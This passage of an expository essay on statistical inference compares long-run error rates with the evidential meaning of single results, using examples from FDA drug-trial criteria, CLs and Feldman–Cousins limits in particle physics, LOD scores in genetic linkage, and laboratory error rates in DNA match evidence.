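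The 7.5% is the rate over repetitions of the new trial alone. If companies took every drug into a second trial whatever the first one found, and always pooled the results, ineffective drugs would pass 2.5% of the time overall. But companies mostly drop drugs with poor early results, so the regulator sees a selected group. Pooling makes sense if the early trial is relevant and the company hasn't picked it because it was favourable. The FDA accepted such an analysis in 2022, when it approved Rebyota, a treatment made from donated gut bacteria that prevents a recurring bowel infection, after a trial whose main analysis formally included data from an earlier one.

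When the FDA and a company agree not to calibrate a trial to α, the FDA suggests other long-run checks. One is to simulate many trials and calculate the share of declared successes in which the drug works. This is one minus the share of false findings, and it depends on the assumed prior, so the FDA recommends repeating the calculation with pessimistic priors. The FDA therefore doesn't require a fixed limit on α in every trial, but a company that wants to do without one must agree on a different criterion with the agency in advance. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, similarly warns companies not to read the draft as saying only that "Bayes is allowed".

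### The single drug and the stream of applications

The lamp manufacturer could treat the share of bad batches as given, but a regulator can't do the same with ineffective drugs, because its rule affects which drugs companies choose to test. If one success at the 0.025 level were enough, a company that tested only inert pills would win an approval about once in every 40 trials. At $30 million per trial, each approval would cost $1.2 billion, far less than some drugs earn. If the company needed two successes and ran a second trial only after a first success, it would need about 1,640 trials per approval, at a cost of about $49 billion. An actual single-trial policy isn't this lenient, since the FDA also asks for confirmatory evidence. A strict limit on error rates protects future patients the way refused lots protect lamp buyers, by making poor quality unprofitable.

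A patient can't tell from the limit how good the evidence is for a particular drug. Suppose a trial had a power of 0.9, and the drug either has the effect the trial was designed to detect or has none. A result that just reaches a p-value of 0.025 is only about three times as probable if the drug works as if it doesn't. If half of the drugs tested in such trials work, the probability that this one does is about 75%, although 97% of the drugs approved on one trial work. If one in ten works, the probability is only 25%. A drug approved under the same rule with a far smaller p-value could be nearly certain to work.

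A regulator therefore has good reason both to publish its criterion in advance and to examine how far each drug's results exceed it. The June draft allows for this, since the FDA considers the size of the p-value or the posterior probability when judging how persuasive a trial is.

It is harder to say how much the criterion should vary between drugs. A fixed level ignores what is already known about a drug and how badly patients need it, while a level that depends on the prior gives companies a reason to exaggerate how promising their drugs are. The manufacturer has no reason to exaggerate, because he would only be deceiving himself. *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, suggests asking the FDA for examples of when it would accept a looser threshold and when it would demand a stricter one. Published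 examples would let a company predict how the FDA will treat its drug, and let outsiders check whether the FDA treats similar drugs alike.

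## Reports on a single result in physics, genetics and court

A regulator can defend its criterion by how it performs over many drugs. A physicist may have only one count to publish after running a detector for years, and a jury hears about one bloodstain. The physicist's readers and the jury want to know what that single result means, and long-run rates affect the answer in different ways.

### Three events expected, none observed

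Physicists who search for a new process often count events in a detector. Some of these events are background, which means that known processes produced them. Suppose that the background averages $b = 3$ events per experiment and that the new process, if it exists, adds a signal averaging $\theta$ events. The count $n$ then follows a Poisson distribution:

$$P(n \mid \theta) = \frac{(\theta+b)^n}{n!}\,e^{-(\theta+b)}.$$

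If the physicist finds no clear signal, she reports an upper limit on $\theta$. The standard 90% method excludes every value of $\theta$ that would give a count as low as hers less than 10% of the time. If she observes no events, the probability of a count that low is $e^{-(\theta+3)}$, which is below 10% when $\theta + 3$ is greater than 2.30. Her upper limit is therefore −0.70. But a signal can't be negative, so she has excluded every possible value of $\theta$, including zero.

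The procedure still has its stated coverage, because the limit is wrong at most 10% of the time whatever the signal. If there is no signal, about 5% of such experiments record no events, and the limit is wrong only in those. If the signal is 1, the limit is wrong about 9% of the time. But this physicist knows that her own limit is wrong. Feldman and Cousins (1997), in *A Unified Approach to the Classical Statistical Analysis of Small Signals*, note that she could publish it anyway and the whole set of limits would keep its coverage, but they add that this "is not very comforting".

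The same problem is harder to notice when the limit is a possible value. With one event observed, the limit is 0.89, which excludes a signal of 1. Yet one event is only about twice as probable with no signal as with a signal of 1. *Confidence Level Computation for Combining Searches with Small Statistics* notes that too few events can exclude any signal, however small, at high confidence, and calls this a "disturbing property" of the standard method. If the physicist sees no events, she excludes even a signal of 0.01, although her data are 99% as probable with that signal as without it.

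### The CLs method

Physicists developed a remedy called CLs at the Large Electron-Positron collider (LEP) at CERN, and later used it at the Large Hadron Collider. They divide the probability used by the standard method by the same probability without a signal:

$$\text{CL}_s = \frac{P(N \le n \mid \text{signal } \theta \text{ and background})}{P(N \le n \mid \text{background only})}.$$

A 90% limit excludes $\theta$ only if this ratio is below 0.10. With no events, the ratio is $e^{-(\theta+b)}/e^{-b} = e^{-\theta}$, so the upper limit on $\theta$ is 2.30 whatever the background.

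The numerator is the type I error probability of a test that rejects the signal when the count is $n$ or lower, and the denominator is the test's power if there is no signal. A ratio of 0.10 means that a count of $n$ or lower is ten times as probable without the signal as with it. This is the likelihood ratio for someone who knows only that the test rejected the signal. A physicist who uses CLs therefore can't exclude a signal that her experiment had almost no chance of detecting.

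CLs can also be interpreted using a reference set. The background can't have produced more events than the physicist observed in total, so if she saw none, there were no background events either. CLs is the frequency of counts as low as hers among repetitions in which the background produced no more events than she observed in total. This reasoning doesn't give CLs a coverage of exactly 90%, because the total isn't an ancillary statistic and its distribution depends on the signal. CLs also equals the posterior probability of a signal larger than $\theta$ for a Bayesian whose prior is uniform over all non-negative signals.

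*Frequentist limit setting in effective field theories* (2015) notes that CLs, by construction, isn't expected to give the correct coverage. In this example the CLs limit is never below 2.30, so it is never wrong when the true signal is smaller. For a signal of 3, it is right about 98% of the time. This caution reduces power. If there is no signal, the standard method excludes a signal of 4 in about 65% of experiments, while CLs does so in about 42%.

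*CLs Physicist Presentation*, a set of slides hosted by CERN, explains why physicists accept this. Physicists don't like to publish results they know are wrong, "even if just unlucky". They also often test a whole map of models at once, for example with different particle masses. Without protection, a 95% method would leave a "5% dusting" of falsely excluded models across the region that the experiment couldn't reach. Someone who judges the map by its overall error rate could tolerate that, but a theorist who looks up one excluded model couldn't tell whether the experiment had really tested it or the background had happened to be low.

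### The Feldman–Cousins intervals

Feldman and Cousins wanted to avoid empty intervals without giving up coverage. For each possible signal, they choose which counts are compatible with it. The interval consists of all signals compatible with the observed count. Their innovation was the order in which they add counts to the set of compatible counts.

With a signal of 0.5 and a background of 3, the probability of observing no events is 0.030. Even the physically possible signal that best fits a count of zero, which is no signal, gives a probability of only 0.050, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 0.61. Feldman and Cousins rank the counts by this ratio and add them to the compatible set, starting with the highest ratio, until their total probability reaches at least 90%. For a signal of 0.5, the set includes every count from zero to six, so observing no events doesn't exclude this signal.

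The method also prevents the loss of coverage that occurs when physicists decide after seeing the data whether to publish an upper limit or a two-sided interval, as many do. Suppose a measurement has a bell-shaped error, and a physicist publishes a 90% upper limit if the result is below three standard deviations and a central 90% interval otherwise. If the true value is two standard deviations, her upper limit will be too low 10% of the time, and her two-sided interval will be too high 5% of the time. Her coverage is therefore 85%, although each method has 90% coverage when used alone. Feldman–Cousins intervals change from upper limits to two-sided intervals automatically as the count rises, with no loss of coverage.

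| Events observed, 3 expected | Standard 90% upper limit | CLs 90% upper limit | Feldman–Cousins 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.70 | 2.30 | 0 to 1.08 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 2.84 | 0 to 1.88 |
| 2 | 2.32 | 3.52 | 0 to 3.04 |
| 3 | 3.68 | 4.36 | 0 to 4.42 |
| 6 | 7.53 | 7.60 | 0.15 to 8.47 |

If two experiments both observe no events, the Feldman–Cousins limit is 2.44 for the one with no background and 1.08 for the one with three expected background events, so the worse experiment gets the tighter limit. Feldman and Cousins raise this objection themselves, and ask why expected background that clearly didn't occur should tighten an experiment's limit. They attribute the objection to a tendency to read a confidence interval as a statement about how probable different signals are.

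That is part of the explanation, but the objection doesn't require a prior. In both experiments, a count of zero is about 7.4 times as probable with no signal as with a signal of 2, because the background cancels out of the likelihood ratio. Someone who wants to know what the count shows about the signal therefore has no reason to treat the two results differently. Feldman and Cousins suggest that when the count is below the expected background, physicists should also report the experiment's *sensitivity*, the average limit that such experiments would get if there were no signal. For a background of 3, the sensitivity is 4.42. A reader who sees 1.08 next to 4.42 can tell that luck had a lot to do with the low limit.

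In *Presentation of Search Results*, Read recommends CLs for excluding signals and the Feldman–Cousins method for measuring established ones. This makes sense because the methods differ most at low counts.

### Does an interval say anything about the signal?

The physicist Frank Porter thinks both remedies start from a mistake. In *Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution*, Porter (2025) argues that a confidence interval describes the measurement, not the true signal. On this view, the method is working as designed when it gives an upper limit of −0.70. A physicist troubled by that limit really wants to say how large the signal might be, and Porter advises her to use Bayesian methods for that.

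Porter prefers two-sided intervals as descriptions, and recommends a type that F. Garwood published in 1936. With an expected background of 3 events and none observed, the 68% interval for the signal runs from −3 to −1.16. A physicist could cut off the negative part of any interval without reducing its coverage, but she would lose information. If she subtracts the background from the count to estimate the signal, and replaces negative results with zero, she reports the same estimate for counts of zero, one, two and three. The loss matters when physicists combine experiments. If there is no signal, the original estimates average zero over many experiments, but replacing the negative ones with zero raises the average to 0.67 events. Porter also objects that the Feldman–Cousins intervals can make a measurement look too precise. For no events, their 68% interval runs only from 0 to 0.25, while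 the background count alone typically varies by about 1.7.

Feldman's co-author, Cousins, replied the same month in *Comment on Frank Porter, "Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution"* (2025). He agrees that papers should report the count and the expected background, and that the difference between them can be negative. But he denies that the likelihood function exists for negative signals, because signal and background are separate processes with their own Poisson distributions, and a Poisson mean can't be negative. The best estimate of the signal is therefore zero when the count is below the background. He also expects people who want an upper limit to ignore the negative part of Porter's intervals, which will leave them with no interval when all of it is negative. This happened in the 1980s, and physicists resorted to Bayesian intervals.

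Cousins also finds it confusing to say that frequentist methods stop short of inference, since statisticians commonly speak of "frequentist inference". Porter (2025), in *Response to Comment from Robert Cousins*, concedes that his position may be more extreme than much historical precedent. If he could not use the word "likelihood", he would call the function "descriptionhood". He is happy to report a measurement of −2 ± 1 for a signal he knows to be positive, and to infer that the signal is probably not much larger than zero. But he thinks "probably" is vague here until a Bayesian analysis gives it a meaning.

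The dispute over negative likelihoods matters little if a paper gives both the count and the background, because readers can then calculate whichever limit they prefer. Porter has a good case for publishing estimates that others can average. But if an interval only restates the count, its coverage gives readers no basis for a conclusion about the signal. Cousins is right that most readers will draw one from the interval anyway, and a limit of −0.70 is safe only if readers recognise that it just means three events were expected and none appeared.

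### A thousand to one for linkage

Geneticists have long used a threshold that controls error rates and also has a direct meaning for a single result. To detect linkage, they check how often two genes pass from parent to child in the same combination. Half of the children should receive a new combination if the genes are unlinked, and almost none should if the genes are very close together on one chromosome. Ten children with no new combinations are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as probable under complete linkage as under no linkage. The base-10 logarithm of this ratio, called the **LOD score**, is 3.01. Geneticists can add the scores from different families, and by convention they announce linkage when the total reaches 3, a likelihood ratio of 1,000.

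Newton Morton proposed this threshold in 1955, in a paper that Birnbaum cites as an example of Neyman and Pearson's theory in genetics. He chose it partly to control error rates. Geneticists collect families one after another and keep checking the running total. If they choose in advance what strength of linkage to test for, the chance of reaching a ratio of 1,000 for two unlinked genes is at most 1 in 1,000, however often they check.

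His other reason was that linkage is rare. Humans have 22 pairs of chromosomes besides the sex chromosomes, so two genes chosen at random are seldom close together. If one pair of genes in 50 is close enough for a study to detect linkage, a likelihood ratio of 20, which Birnbaum would have called strong evidence, would raise the probability of linkage only to about 29%. A ratio of 1,000 would raise it to about 95%.

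Geneticists usually estimate the strength of linkage from the same data. If two children in twenty have new combinations, the best-fitting rate is 10%, and the likelihood ratio for that rate is about 1,570. The limit of 1 in 1,000 doesn't strictly apply to a ratio calculated this way. But when a large sample is tested only once, a LOD score of 3 at the best-fitting rate corresponds to a one-sided p-value of about 0.0001.

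The threshold applies to the likelihood ratio itself, so even a result that barely reaches it is strong evidence. This is a considerable advantage over the usual rule for drug trials, under which a borderline success can be weak evidence.

### One linkage finding, two uses

Birnbaum noticed that a new linkage finding might serve two purposes. A scientist would use it to decide *that* two genes lie on the same chromosome, while a family might use it to decide whether *to* have another child. He thought the two problems required different concepts, even if the same rule suited both.

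The same rule often won't suit both. Suppose a woman's father has a disease that appears late in life and is caused by a single copy of a faulty gene. She has a 50% chance of having inherited that copy, so each of her children has a 25% chance. Geneticists suspect that a harmless marker is linked to the gene, with a new combination of the two in 10% of children. The woman has inherited the version of the marker that goes with the healthy copy in her father's family. If the linkage is real, her risk is 10% and each child's is 5%. If it isn't, her risk is still 50% and each child's is still 25%.

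Suppose again that one pair of genes in 50 is linked. A LOD score of 3 then makes the linkage 95% probable and lowers each child's estimated risk to about 6%. A LOD score of 2 makes it 67% probable and lowers the estimated risk to about 12%. The weaker finding is too uncertain to put on the chromosome map, because about a third of such claims would be wrong. But it still halves the estimated risk, and a couple who were undecided at 25% could reasonably act on it.

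Birnbaum accepted that when a formal model of a decision is accurate, a separate judgement of the evidence may be unnecessary or even distracting. The couple's case comes close to this if they trust all the probabilities and know how much each outcome matters to them. He thought that when no formal model is realistic enough, people may naturally seek evidence first and use it as a basis for their decision.

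### A DNA match and the laboratory's mistakes

In court, a long-run error rate can be part of the evidence. Suppose a laboratory reports that a suspect's DNA profile matches a bloodstain, and that the probability of an unrelated person having this profile is one in a billion. If the suspect left the blood, the laboratory would almost certainly report a match, so the match seems a billion times as probable if the blood is his as if it is an unrelated person's.

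But the jury hasn't seen the two profiles match. It has heard a report that they do, and laboratories sometimes mislabel tubes or contaminate samples. Let $m$ be the probability of a chance match and $e$ the probability that the laboratory would report a match when the profiles differ. The likelihood ratio for the *report* is approximately

$$\frac{1}{m + e(1-m)}.$$

If $e$ is one in a thousand, the ratio is about 1,000. Testing more DNA sites to reduce $m$ to one in a trillion would barely change it, while reducing $e$ to one in ten thousand would make the report ten times as strong.

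Whether the likelihood ratio is a billion or 1,000 can decide a case. If 10,000 other people could have left the blood and nothing else points to the suspect, a ratio of a billion makes him almost certainly the source. With a ratio of 1,000, the probability that he is the source is only about 9%, because the laboratory would falsely report a match for about ten of the others if it tested them all.

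Neyman used error rates to justify a policy, but here the rate is needed to interpret a single report, because it gives the probability of that report if the suspect is not the source. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which advised Barack Obama, took a similar view of forensic comparisons generally. It said an examiner's claim that two samples are similar is scientifically meaningless without an estimate of how accurate such claims are.

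The court still has to choose a suitable error rate. A laboratory's overall rate may be too low for a faint mixture of several people's DNA and too high for a large, clean bloodstain. The rate should also include only mistakes that would have implicated this suspect. Swapping the stain with a sample from an unrelated case usually causes a false exclusion, but contaminating it with the suspect's own blood causes a false match.

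A second laboratory can reduce the uncertainty by testing another part of the stain. If both laboratories have a false-match rate of one in a thousand and their mistakes are independent, two reported matches have a likelihood ratio of about a million. But if the police contaminated the stain before dividing it, both laboratories will report the same false match.

It is also hard to show that a false-match rate is very low. If a laboratory makes no false matches in 1,000 tests on profiles that differ, the 90% upper limit on its false-match rate is about 2.3 per 1,000. A physicist who sees no events and expects no background gets the standard limit of 2.30 events for the same reason. Lowering the laboratory's limit to one in a billion would take about 2.3 billion such tests without a false match.
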